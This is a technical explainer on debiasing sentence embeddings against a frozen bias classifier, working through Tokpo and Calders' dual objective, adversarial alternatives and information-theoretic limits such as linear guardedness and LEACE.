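# Debiasing Sentence Embeddings Against a Frozen Bias Classifier, and What It Costs in Content

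## Sentence embeddings, bias, and three meanings of removing it

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a neural network, the encoder, produces to represent a whole sentence. Search engines, recommendation systems and hiring software compare texts by comparing these vectors. Besides the sentence's topic, an embedding may reflect the gender of the people mentioned, the writer's dialect, or a stereotype that the encoder learned from its training text. Debiasing an embedding means removing one such property, the protected attribute, while keeping the rest, the content.

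One method trains the encoder to produce embeddings that a pretrained bias classifier with frozen weights scores as neutral, while keeping them close to the originals. Tokpo and Calders (2022) called this a dual objective in *Text Style Transfer for Bias Mitigation using Masked Language Modeling* and used it to rewrite gender-biased text.

Such a method could be used to rewrite biased job advertisements. Tokpo and Calders cite a survey experiment in which wording that favoured one gender made a job less appealing to everyone else, regardless of the job's gender stereotype. They also mention hyperpartisan news, and hiding an author's gender to protect privacy or prevent discrimination. The other major use is screening job candidates. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, describes hiring software that turns CVs and job advertisements into vectors and ranks candidates by how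 close the vectors are, so any bias in the embeddings affects the ranking before other rules apply. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, and New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of automated hiring tools.

### From a sentence to a vector

In an example from Tokpo and Calders, the model is meant to change "all the mothers working in the company" to "all the parents working in the company", leaving every other word the same.

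The paper's encoder is a version of BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. BERT splits the phrase into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a vector of 768 numbers for each. The vector for a token depends on its neighbours, so swapping "mothers" for "parents" also changes the vectors for "working" and "company". The encoder then pools the token vectors into one by averaging them, so each number in the sentence embedding is the average of the numbers in the same position in the token vectors. No single number in the embedding encodes "mothers", and the word may affect all 768, so deleting one entry can't debias the embedding.

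Averaging BERT's output does not by itself give a good measure of meaning. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compared embeddings with human ratings of sentence similarity on seven datasets. Averaged BERT vectors reached a mean rank correlation of 54.8 (on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement), below the 61.3 reached by averaging fixed word vectors, a much simpler method. Training BERT further on about a million labelled sentence pairs raised the figure to 74.9. How much an embedding's position reflects content therefore depends on the encoder's training.

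The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products, and the denominator divides that sum by the vectors' lengths. The result ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025).

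Made-up embeddings of three numbers can show the arithmetic. Suppose the "mothers" phrase is (6, 3, 2) and the "parents" phrase is (6, 0, 0). The 6 is what the phrases share, and the 3 and the 2 are two separate traces of gender. Real embeddings don't have positions labelled this way. Multiplying the two embeddings position by position and adding the results gives 36. Their lengths are 7 and 6, so the cosine is 36/42, or 0.86.

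A cosine of 0.86 means little unless we know which encoder produced it. Yadav measured the average cosine between men's and women's biographies within each of 28 professions. One family of encoders gave 0.38 and another 0.78, largely because some encoders crowd all their vectors into a narrower cone, regardless of gender. Training one encoder further to imitate a teacher model's outputs lowered its average cosine from 0.78 to 0.60, which looks like a large increase in bias. But when Yadav shifted the embeddings to have a mean of zero, or removed their dominant directions, the difference became unstable and sometimes changed sign.

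### How a classifier scores a vector

A classifier takes a vector and returns a probability for each class, for example "biased" and "neutral". The simplest kind multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total z to a probability with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose a classifier gives the second number a weight of 2, ignores the others, and has a constant of −3. The "mothers" phrase then has a total of 2 × 3 − 3 = 3, which gives a 0.95 probability of "biased". The "parents" phrase has a total of 2 × 0 − 3 = −3, which gives a probability of 0.05.

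The weights are learned from labelled examples. For each example, training computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the correct class. In a worked case from Jurafsky and Martin, a probability of 0.70 for the correct class gives a loss of 0.36, and a probability of 0.30 gives a loss of 1.2. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Each weight changes in proportion to the error times the number it multiplies, so if that number is zero in every training example, the weight never changes.

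The same loss can train an encoder. If we freeze the detector's weights and set the correct class for the "mothers" phrase to "neutral", the loss is about 3. Training can then reduce the loss only by changing the embedding.

An auditor can also use a classifier to test whether the attribute is still recoverable after debiasing. The auditor trains this new classifier, called a probe, on the finished embeddings. It may have the same design as the bias detector, but the encoder had no chance to adapt to it.

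### What people call bias

The word covers several things in this literature, and a method that removes one can leave the others where they were.

Tokpo and Calders are concerned with wording, and they trained their detector to separate biased text from neutral text. "Mothers" slants the sentence if the event was open to every parent, much as masculine phrasing slants a job advertisement. But whether a gendered word is biased depends on the facts. If the company invited only mothers, "parents" is a mistake. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Content Conditional Debiasing for Fair Text Embedding*, therefore want embeddings to keep some gender information. The embedding of a text about a father raising a child should still reflect that he is a father. They require the embeddings of the male and female versions of a text to be equally far from that of the neutral version, but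 not identical to it.

Sentence embeddings can also carry traces of the author, which are a separate problem. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, studied tweets such as "Going over Bae house" and "Been doing Spanish homework for 2 hours". Neither mentions race, but classifiers labeled both correctly from the wording, in a dataset that uses African-American and Standard American English as proxies for the writer's race. They also tested a popular encoder that its makers had trained only to predict emojis. New classifiers trained on its embeddings identified the writer's race 84.7% of the time, gender 67.2% and age group 67.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Rewriting "mothers" as "parents" does not remove these traces, because the sentence still has the same author.

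An encoder also learns associations that the sentence itself does not contain. Jurafsky and Martin recount the best-known case, from word embeddings trained on news. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "computer programmer" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest occupation is "homemaker". *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) traces how researchers later extended such tests from single words to whole sentences. The phrase "all the parents working in the company", for example, has no gendered word, but Deng and colleagues note that training text often pairs raising children with women. An encoder trained on such text may place the phrase nearer to "mothers" than to "fathers".

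### Three goals

Removing bias from an embedding can mean that one classifier now scores it as neutral, that no classifier can recover an attribute such as gender from it, or that decisions based on it treat groups alike. *Null It Out* (2020), which presents a method for removing attributes, gives two goals that are easy to confuse: word embeddings should not encode gender stereotypes, and decisions on hiring or loans should not depend on race, gender or age.

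#### A neutral verdict from one classifier

Training against a frozen detector directly optimizes for this goal. Achieving it may be most of what anyone needs from a tool that rewrites job advertisements, provided that human readers agree with the detector.

An embedding can still encode gender after the detector stops classifying it as biased. Suppose training changes the embedding of the "mothers" phrase from (6, 3, 2) to (6, 0, 2). The detector's probability of "biased" drops from 0.95 to 0.05, the same as for the "parents" phrase. But the third number is still 2, and a probe that puts weight on it will separate the two phrases. The detector could have missed that number simply because it was zero in all its training texts.

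Requiring the encoder to preserve content makes the problem worse in this example. The cosine between (6, 0, 2) and the original (6, 3, 2) is 0.90, and removing the 2 as well would lower it to 0.86. An encoder that has to stay close to the original therefore does better if it keeps any trace of gender that the detector misses. Giving the third number a weight of 1 in the detector would not be enough, because the embedding (6, −1, 2) would then get the same neutral score, with the −1 cancelling the 2.

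#### No leakage

Elazar and Goldberg say that an attribute has leaked if someone can train a classifier to predict it from the embedding with better than chance accuracy, and that it is guarded if nobody can. A guarded attribute is statistically independent of the embedding, so seeing the embedding does not change the odds that the text belongs to either group. An organisation needs this guarantee if it gives embeddings to others and cannot control what they do with them.

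No single test can establish that a protected attribute cannot be recovered from embeddings. In one of Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, a classifier that kept learning throughout the debiasing ended at 49.0% accuracy, no better than chance, while a new classifier of the same design reached 56.0% on the same embeddings. A probe may also fail only because it is too weak. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) likewise notes that downstream users may recover a protected attribute if their models are more powerful than those used to obscure it.

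#### Equal treatment

Here, removing bias means removing it from the decision, and there is more than one standard for that. Demographic parity holds when both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate. Equality of odds holds when the rates match among people who deserve the same answer. For example, women and men are invited at the same rate among the qualified, and also among the unqualified.

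If a decision uses only the embedding, and the embedding has no leakage, the decision satisfies demographic parity but not necessarily equality of odds. A hypothetical encoder sends both the "mothers" and the "parents" phrase to (6, 0, 0), so no probe can tell them apart, and reduces each whole CV to 1 or 0. A firm invites everyone whose CV gets a 1.

| Applicants | How many | Have a 1 and get an invitation |
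|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 50 | 50 |
| Unqualified men | 50 | 0 |
| Qualified women | 50 | 25 |
| Unqualified women | 50 | 25 |

Fifty men and fifty women have a 1, so knowing the number doesn't help predict gender, and the firm invites half of each group. But it invites every qualified man and only half of the qualified women. Something like this could happen if the encoder had learned what a qualification looks like mainly from men's CVs, and its output for women's CVs was close to random.

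Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that, on balanced data like theirs, an embedding without leakage does guarantee equality of odds. They show that the invitation rates for qualified and unqualified people must add up to the same total for both groups, but then wrongly treat the separate rates as equal. In the table, the totals are equal (1 + 0 for men, ½ + ½ for women) but the separate rates are not.

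Even demographic parity depends on the population, so a hiring tool that satisfies it for one pool of applicants can violate it for the next. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee parity for every classifier built on it across all possible populations. In most papers that report success, the designer can see the data used for evaluation. Later components can also introduce bias. Deng and colleagues give the example of medical records in which only women have colds. A system trained on those records may link women with colds even if the embedding encodes gender equally for both sexes.

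A system can also have an association available and make little use of it. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight current language models with Chilean surnames. When asked to divide 100 points among levels of social status, the models gave surnames typical of the elite between 6 and 62 more high-status points than common ones. The same models then scored applications identical except for the name. In five of the eight, the effect of an elite surname was statistically equivalent to zero, within a tenth of a standard deviation, and the other three showed no consistent advantage. Models with stronger associations were not reliably more biased in their decisions, although eight models are too few to estimate that relationship well. The study used prompted models rather than classifiers on top of embeddings, so it supports the distinction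 between association and treatment more than it supports any claim about debiasing.

Other evidence on that link is mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that early studies, mostly on word embeddings, found that debiasing had weak or inconsistent effects on later outcomes, while some work on prompted models and on summarisation found stronger effects. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) suggests that mismatched measures may explain part of the disagreement. It used the same measures for the pretrained model and for the task, and found that bias can carry over from one to the other.

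## How the dual objective trains an embedding against a frozen classifier

Tokpo and Calders' rewriting system has four components. The dual objective trains one of them, the latent-content encoder, which reads the whole biased sentence and outputs an embedding that should keep the meaning but not the gender bias. The other three hide the biased words, produce vectors for the gaps, and combine those vectors with the embedding to choose replacements.

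### Two losses on one embedding

The latent-content encoder is a BERT model. Given "The event was kid-friendly for all the mothers working in the company", it averages its token vectors into a sentence embedding, written ẑ. A second BERT model, the reference encoder, reads the same sentence and outputs z. Tokpo and Calders pretrained the reference encoder to capture both the bias and the content, then froze it.

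The first loss measures how far ẑ has turned away from z. Over N sentences it is

content loss = (1/N) Σ (cos(ẑ, z) − 1)²

A sentence contributes 0 if the two embeddings point the same way, 0.04 if their cosine is 0.8, and 1 if they are at right angles.

The second loss comes from the frozen bias detector, which scores ẑ. It is the cross-entropy with "neutral" as the correct class for every sentence:

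neutrality loss = −Σ log P(neutral | ẑ)

The balance weight λ combines the two:

total loss = (1 − λ) × content loss + λ × neutrality loss

At λ = 0, the encoder does best by copying z, including its bias. At λ = 1, it could output the same neutral embedding for every sentence. Tokpo and Calders set λ to 0.5 in both their experiments. One neutralised online comments, and the other changed Yelp reviews by women to look as if men had written them.

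Neither loss needs an example of a correct rewrite, which helps because collections of biased sentences paired with neutral versions are rare. Training also has a gradient to follow, because an embedding changes smoothly with the network's weights. Scoring generated text would not provide this gradient, because choosing a word is a discrete step and a small change in the weights usually leaves the word the same.

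### One training step

Suppose a batch contains only the "mothers" sentence. Both encoders process it, and the detector scores ẑ. Backpropagation then works backwards from the total loss and calculates how a small change in each number along the way would affect that loss.

For a detector that only multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results, the gradient of the neutrality loss with respect to ẑ is P(biased) times the detector's weights. The made-up detector from the previous section had a weight of 2 on the second number and gave the "mothers" embedding (6, 3, 2) a 0.95 probability of "biased". The gradient is therefore 1.9 in the second position and 0 in the others. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers the 3. The detector's weights set the direction of this change, but training doesn't change the weights.

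Since ẑ is an average over n tokens, each token's vector receives 1/n of the gradient, so the vectors for "working" and "company" receive the same gradient as the one for "mothers". The gradient then passes back through the layers of the latent-content encoder. Training changes only the weights in those layers.

If both encoders start from the same weights, ẑ initially equals z, so the squared content loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The first update therefore depends only on the detector. Once the embedding has moved, the content loss begins to counteract the change.

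### What the pretrained parts supply

In this method, "content" means everything the reference encoder put into z, including the bias, so the content loss penalises even a perfect removal of the bias. In the three-number example from the previous section, removing both traces of gender from the "mothers" embedding gives a content loss of 0.02. The two losses conflict by design, so training can only find a compromise between them.

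The detector learns what counts as "bias" from its labels. For the comments, Tokpo and Calders used the Jigsaw dataset, in which annotators gave each comment scores for particular demographic groups. They counted a comment as biased if its male or female score was at least 0.5, and as neutral otherwise. But in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) used the dataset's gender scores to sort comments into male and female ones. Many of the "biased" comments may therefore only mention a man or a woman. In one sample output, the system replaces "man" with "driver" in a comment whose writer hoped the man had learned his lesson, although it is hard to see a bias there. In the published version of the 2022 paper, Tokpo and Calders acknowledge that the training labels define "biased", and that explicit gender terms may be welcome in some settings,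 such as discussions of sexism.

For the Yelp reviews, the detector's classes were female and male authors, and "male" took the place of "neutral" in the loss.

The latent-content encoder starts from the weights of Reimers and Gurevych's Sentence-BERT (SBERT), so training begins with useful sentence embeddings. This helps the content loss only if the reference encoder embeds sentences similarly. Two separately trained networks can map the same sentence to vectors in unrelated directions, in which case the cosine between their outputs would not measure similarity in content.

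Freezing the reference encoder and the detector also keeps the training objective fixed. For a given sentence, z and the detector's boundary never change, so the loss is a fixed function of ẑ that ordinary gradient descent can lower. Tokpo and Calders trained for four epochs (passes through the data), and a lower loss in the fourth than in the first would mean progress on the same objective.

### How far λ moves the embedding

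A balance weight of 0.5 sounds even-handed, but its effect depends on the scales of the two losses. An example in two dimensions is small enough to solve. Let every embedding have length 1 and lie at an angle θ, so that ẑ = (cos θ, sin θ). The first number is content and the second is bias. The original embedding z is (0.8, 0.6), at an angle of 36.9°. The detector's output is

P(biased) = σ(5 sin θ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

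It gives z a probability of 0.95, and its boundary, where the probability is 0.5, lies at 0°. For one sentence, the total loss is

(1 − λ)(1 − cos d)² + λ log(1 + e^(5 sin θ)), where d = 36.9° − θ

At the minimum, the pull of the content loss back towards z equals the push from the detector:

2(1 − λ)(1 − cos d) sin d = 5λ cos θ σ(5 sin θ)

Solving this numerically for several values of λ gives the following results.

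| λ | Angle of ẑ | Bias coordinate | P(biased) | Cosine with z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.9° | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 17.2° | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | −1.2° | −0.02 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | −19.5° | −0.33 | 0.16 | 0.55 |

An embedding with no bias would lie at 0° and have a cosine of 0.80 with z. Training reaches that point when λ is about 0.09. When λ is 0.5, training goes well past that point, and the bias coordinate ends up with the opposite sign and more than half its original size. The cosine with z falls by a further 0.25 after the bias has already reached zero.

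This happens partly because the neutrality loss is a cross-entropy, which never reaches zero. Even when P(neutral) is 0.84, the loss is 0.17, and moving further from the boundary lowers it. The squared content loss also penalizes moderate turns only slightly. At 0° it is only 0.04, while the neutrality loss is 0.69.

The exact angles depend on the set-up. With a detector four times as steep, the embedding stops at −10.6° and keeps a cosine of 0.68, because the detector becomes confident sooner. The example also fixes the length of the embedding. Cosine similarity does not depend on length, so once ẑ is on the neutral side, a real encoder might lower the neutrality loss by making ẑ longer, without raising the content loss.

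The paper's formulas average the content loss over the sentences but sum the neutrality loss. Taken literally, they multiply the detector's influence by the number of sentences in the batch. With 32 sentences like the one above and λ = 0.5, the embedding would end at about −52°, where its cosine with z is only 0.03. If the code averages both losses, as common software does by default, this multiplication doesn't occur. Tokpo and Calders give no batch size. They chose λ after trying some values and left a fuller study of tuning to later work.

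### Earlier methods that edited the vector directly

Researchers had used classifiers to steer a pretrained model's vectors for several years before 2022. In *Latent Constraints*, Engel, Hoffman and Roberts (2017) did this with images of faces. They trained a classifier to predict attributes such as hair and expression from the vectors of a pretrained autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a vector and reconstructs the image from it. To change a face, they adjusted its vector along the classifier's gradient until the score passed a threshold. A second classifier, which they called a "realism" constraint, kept the vector in the region that decoded to plausible images.

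In another version, Engel and colleagues trained a network to shift random vectors so that they produced faces with chosen attributes, and updated the classifier along with it. Adding a penalty for distance cut a weighted measure of the squared shift from 80.7 to 17.0. A separate classifier's accuracy in recognising the chosen attributes fell only from 94.2% to 92.8%, so most of the movement had been unnecessary. Without the penalty, the separate classifier was slightly more accurate on the generated faces than on real photographs (93.6%), possibly because the generated faces had exaggerated features. The overshoot at λ = 0.5 is a similar effect.

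In *Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation*, Wang, Hua and Wan (2019) edited a sentence's vector to change its class, such as from a negative review to a positive one. They looked for the vector closest to the original among those that a trained classifier assigns to the target class. Each step subtracts a multiple of the classifier's gradient from the vector without changing the classifier's weights. The algorithm tries small multiples first and stops when the classifier's output is close enough to the target. A decoder then turns the vector into a sentence.

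The dual objective stores this kind of edit in the encoder's weights, so a new sentence needs only one pass through the network and no search. But nothing checks each sentence individually, so when training ends, some embeddings may still be on the biased side and others may have moved further than they needed to. Tokpo and Calders cite neither of these earlier works. *Plug and Play Autoencoders for Conditional Text Generation* (Mai, Pappas and colleagues, 2020) cites both and had already combined a cosine loss with a frozen classifier's loss in one weighted sum.

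A training loss can also be designed to stop applying once a target is met. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) describes a method that learns a linear map on the features of a frozen image model. Training pushes some pairs of images apart and pulls others together, and each pair stops contributing to the loss once its similarity reaches a set margin. Replacing these losses with ones that never switch off lowered the paper's worst-case accuracy measure by 4.84 percentage points on UrbanCars, an image benchmark. The method uses no bias classifier, so the result only suggests that a similar limit on the neutrality loss would help.

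### An adversary that keeps learning

The main alternative to a frozen detector is a classifier that keeps learning while the encoder changes. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) developed this technique in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* for a different purpose. They wanted to train an image classifier on one kind of image, such as labelled synthetic pictures, and use it on another, such as real photographs. To make the classifier work on both kinds, they trained the network to produce features that did not reveal which kind it had received.

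Elazar and Goldberg applied the technique to text. An encoder h turns a tweet x into a vector h(x). A task classifier c predicts a label y from the vector, such as whether the tweet's sentiment is positive. The adversary a predicts a protected attribute s, such as the writer's race. Training pursues two goals at once:

adversary: minimise L(a(h(x)), s)

encoder and task classifier: minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − k L(a(h(x)), s)

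Here L is the cross-entropy loss, and k sets how strongly the encoder works against the adversary. The papers call this constant λ, but it is not the dual objective's balance weight. This is a minimax problem because the adversary's weights change to minimise a loss that the encoder's weights change to maximise. "Content" now means whatever the task classifier needs, and no loss term keeps the vector close to an original vector.

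Standard software adjusts every weight to lower the same loss, so without a correction it would train the encoder to make the attribute easier to predict. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer leaves the vector unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −k on the backward pass. The adversary's weights receive the ordinary gradient, so it gets better at predicting the attribute, while the encoder's weights receive the reversed gradient, so it learns to make the attribute harder to predict.

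Reversing the gradient can push an embedding the same way as setting the target to "neutral", but it gives the encoder the weakest signal when the attribute is easiest to detect. For the made-up detector, with its weight of 2 and its 0.95 probability of "biased" for the "mothers" embedding, setting the target to "neutral" gave a gradient of 1.9. Gradient reversal with k = 1 gives only about 0.1, because the adversary is right and its loss is so close to zero that a small change in the embedding barely affects it.

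Gradient reversal also needs an adversary that keeps learning. Against a frozen detector, it would push biased embeddings towards "neutral" and neutral ones towards "biased". The two groups would eventually swap places, and anyone who noticed could recover the attribute by inverting the scores. A learning adversary adjusts to the swap, so swapping the groups doesn't help the encoder.

### A neutral target or an undecided one

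Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, avoid the swap by changing the encoder's target. They wanted a hate-speech classifier that does not treat African-American English as a sign of abuse. Their encoder and task classifier minimise

α L(c(h(x)), y) + (1 − α) L(a(h(x)), 0.5)

The second term is lowest when the adversary gives each dialect a probability of 0.5. Park and Cho (2023), in *Adversarial Discriminator to Mitigate Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, get a similar effect by randomising the gender labels, because the loss averaged over the two labels equals the loss for a target of 0.5.

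In the two-dimensional example, replacing the neutrality loss with this one and keeping λ at 0.5 puts the embedding at 1.9° instead of −19.5° and raises its cosine with z from 0.55 to 0.82. The detector now stops pushing the embedding at a certain point, so the embedding does not overshoot.

The choice of target also affects how close the embeddings of biased and neutral sentences end up. Suppose a neutral sentence's embedding starts at 0°. With "neutral" as the target and λ = 0.5, the encoder moves it to about −35°, because the loss still falls in that direction. This leaves it 16° from the formerly biased sentence at −19.5°. The detector now scores both as neutral, but a new classifier with its boundary between them would separate them. With a target of 0.5, the neutral sentence stays at 0°, and the gap is only 2°. Tokpo and Calders describe training on biased sentences only, but a deployed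 tool could also receive neutral ones.

The sensible target depends on the detector's classes. If they are "biased" and "neutral", a score of 0.5 means that the sentence is borderline, and a company rewriting its job advertisements would want a score closer to "neutral". If the classes are "female" and "male", neither is neutral, and 0.5 is the natural target for hiding the author's gender. In their experiment on Yelp reviews, Tokpo and Calders instead push every review towards "male", which disguises a woman's writing as a man's.

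The weights in these formulas are not comparable across papers. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which puts 95% of the weight on hiding the dialect. Their encoder does not necessarily remove more information than an encoder trained with λ = 0.5, because the two methods measure content with different losses. Xia and colleagues found that larger values of α easily led to overfitting and a sharp drop in accuracy on new data, while values near zero badly damaged hate-speech detection.

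### What freezing gives up

Training can alternate between freezing the adversary and updating it. Xia and colleagues train the adversary for two epochs, then the encoder and task classifier for two, and repeat this for ten rounds. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) describes a similar ten-round procedure that freezes the adversary while the encoder changes, then retrains the adversary on the new embeddings. Within a round, the encoder trains against a fixed classifier, much as in the dual objective, but the adversary trains again before the encoder's next update and can detect remaining traces of the attribute.

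Tokpo and Calders' detector is frozen during training, so a trace of gender that it misses at the start can remain at the end. In the published version of their paper, they list adversarial learning as a possible improvement.

A frozen detector can also become unreliable as the embeddings change. Tokpo and Calders (2023) trained a system that swaps the gender in a text, such as turning "he" into "she" and "Mark" into "Helen". They considered checking its output with a classifier on sentence embeddings but decided against it. They argue that each update to the system changes what the numbers in its embeddings represent, so the classifier becomes insensitive to the new embeddings. Instead, they gave a frozen classifier the system's scores for every word in the vocabulary. These scores keep their meaning after an update because each position always stands for the same word, such as "mother".

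They report no measurement of this insensitivity, and the problem may be milder in the 2022 method because its content loss keeps ẑ close to the output of a fixed encoder, whereas the 2023 system had no such constraint on its embeddings. But the content loss constrains ẑ only loosely if it is as weak as in the two-dimensional example.

In exchange, freezing the detector avoids the instability of training two networks against each other. When Elazar and Goldberg raised k above 5, training became so unstable that accuracy on the main task stayed at or below 50%, no better than guessing. With a frozen detector, a high λ can still destroy content, but the detector's boundary does not move in response.

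### From the embedding back to words

The system first uses LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a classifier's decision, to find the words that make the text look biased. It replaces those words with blanks and copies the rest of the sentence unchanged, so it never turns ẑ directly into a sentence. In the running example, only "mothers" becomes a blank.

A BERT model trained to fill in missing words then produces a vector for the blank from the words around it. Those words alone don't identify who was working in the company. In a sentence about a kid-friendly event, they might suggest "children", a mistake that Tokpo and Calders use to illustrate the weakness of earlier keyword-replacement methods. The latent-content encoder reads the sentence before the system removes any words, so ẑ can carry the information that the missing word referred to parents. The system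 takes a weighted average of the blank's vector and ẑ, and a one-layer decoder converts the result into a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

The content in ẑ therefore matters only when the system fills in the blanks. If the finished sentence closely resembles the original, that is largely because the system copied most of it, so the resemblance is weak evidence of how much content survived in ẑ.

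Tokpo and Calders trained the decoder only on neutral sentences so that it would favour neutral words. The decoder had to restore the exact words that they had hidden, so they gave it z, which still contains information about those words, instead of ẑ. They also added a second dual objective, which uses a pretrained classifier to check that the finished sentence is neutral. Because words are discrete and would block the gradient, the classifier receives a weighted mixture of possible words during training.

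When the system is in use, the decoder receives ẑ, a kind of embedding it wasn't trained on. This works if the debiased embedding of a biased sentence resembles the original embedding of a neutral one. The dual objective requires only that ẑ has a neutral score and points roughly the same way as z. In the two-dimensional example, the decoder would have learned from neutral sentences at 0° and would then receive an embedding at −19.5°. Engel and colleagues designed their realism constraint to prevent this kind of mismatch, and Mai and colleagues add a similar loss for text. Tokpo and Calders add no such loss. Averaging ẑ with the blank's vector may limit the damage, but they don't report the weights they used.

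The detector may have a similar mismatch. Tokpo and Calders say that it is a fine-tuned BERT model that takes ẑ as input, but they don't say which embeddings they trained it on. A BERT classifier normally takes tokens as input, and its last layer scores vectors that its own lower layers have produced. If Tokpo and Calders applied such a layer to ẑ, its weights would have been learned for a different set of coordinates, and a "neutral" score might have little to do with bias. If they trained the detector on z instead, as Mai and colleagues did with the embeddings of their fixed autoencoder, the coordinates would match at the start, provided that the two encoders began with similar weights. Tokpo and Calders also don't explain how they pretrained the reference encoder. Anyone rebuilding the method would need to check their published code for both details, which determine what the two losses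 measure.

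## What theory says can be removed, and at what cost

When training with the dual objective succeeds, the frozen detector scores the debiased embeddings as neutral. Information theory shows exactly how little this score proves about the information that remains in the embeddings.

### What a fooled classifier proves

The entropy H(A) of a protected attribute A measures how uncertain an observer is about the attribute before seeing the embedding. For two equally common groups, it is 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(A|E) is the uncertainty left for an observer who sees the embedding E and makes perfect use of it. The difference is the mutual information:

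I(A; E) = H(A) − H(A|E)

It is zero only if the attribute and the embedding are statistically independent.

Nobody can calculate H(A|E) directly, because that requires the true probability of each group for every possible embedding. An auditor can, however, measure a classifier's average cross-entropy loss. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, wanted to know how much grammatical information BERT's vectors contain, and split this loss into two parts:

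cross-entropy = H(A|E) + average divergence of the classifier's probabilities from the true ones

The divergence is never negative, so the cross-entropy is never smaller than H(A|E). It follows that

I(A; E) ≥ H(A) − cross-entropy

Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2021), in *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations*, apply this inequality to adversarial debiasing of text. Fooling a classifier raises its cross-entropy and so lowers the right-hand side, but the information actually present, on the left-hand side, does not have to change.

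The three-number example shows how far apart the two sides can be. Suppose half the sentences have the "mothers" embedding (6, 3, 2) and the label "biased", and half have the "parents" embedding (6, 0, 0) and the label "neutral". The detector gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for every sentence. Its cross-entropy is 0.07 bits, so the embeddings contain at least 0.93 bits about the label. Training then changes (6, 3, 2) to (6, 0, 2). The detector's probability for the correct label on the "mothers" sentences falls to 0.05, its average cross-entropy rises to 2.23 bits, and the bound falls to −1.23 bits. This bound is uninformative, because mutual information is never negative. The true value is still 1 bit, because the third number separates the two groups of sentences perfectly.

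The bound is exact only if the classifier outputs the true probabilities. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the best-performing probe available, however complex it is. But even an excellent probe gives only a lower bound on the information that remains.

An upper bound is harder to get. Colombo and colleagues derive one by adding a term for the classifier's own error, but they have to estimate this term with another trained network, and they acknowledge that the result may then no longer be a true upper bound. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to limit how differently any later model could treat two groups. They train an adversary on the finished representations, measure how well it separates the groups on held-out data, and add a statistical margin. On three tabular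 datasets, the disparity stayed within the chosen limit in at least 90% of trials, as intended. However, their proof assumes the best possible adversary, which they approximate in practice with a trained network.

In a strict sense, the dual objective may remove no information. Pimentel and colleagues point out that sentences are countable while vectors can take a continuum of values, so BERT almost certainly gives every sentence a different vector. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from its vector, and with it anything the sentence reveals about the attribute. The same reasoning applies to a debiased encoder unless it maps different sentences to the same point.

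In practice, therefore, the information that matters is what a realistic classifier can use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are useless without the key. The paper defines usable information, for a given class of classifiers, as the amount by which the embedding lowers the smallest cross-entropy that any classifier in the class can achieve. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that an embedding that encodes an attribute in a highly nonlinear way can contain a lot of information about it but little that a simple classifier can use. For linear classifiers, a simple test shows whether the usable information is zero.

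### Linear guardedness

An embedding linearly guards an attribute if no linear classifier can predict the attribute with a lower average loss than the best constant guess. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that this holds exactly when every group has the same mean embedding.

If two groups have the same mean embedding, no linear classifier can distinguish them with a lower average loss than the best constant prediction, provided the loss is convex, as cross-entropy is. This is because the classifier's average loss over each group is at least its loss on the group's mean embedding, and both groups share that embedding.

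Now suppose that the means μ₁ and μ₀ differ. Start with a classifier that ignores the embedding and always outputs p, the share of people in group 1. The gradient of its cross-entropy with respect to its weights is

−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

This is not zero, so a small step against the gradient produces a linear classifier that beats the constant guess.

A frozen linear detector compares the groups along only one direction, so their means can still differ along others.

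Groups with equal means can also still differ in other ways. If one group's embeddings are −1 and 1 along some direction and the other group's are all 0, both means are 0, but squaring the value identifies the group every time. Even a linear score can be informative about the group if someone chooses a threshold directly instead of minimising a convex loss. If the values are −1, −1 and 2 in one group and 1, 1 and −2 in the other, the means are again 0, yet a threshold at 0 classifies two-thirds of cases correctly.

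### The LEACE formula

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the groups' means equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible. It needs no gradient descent, because its solution is a formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

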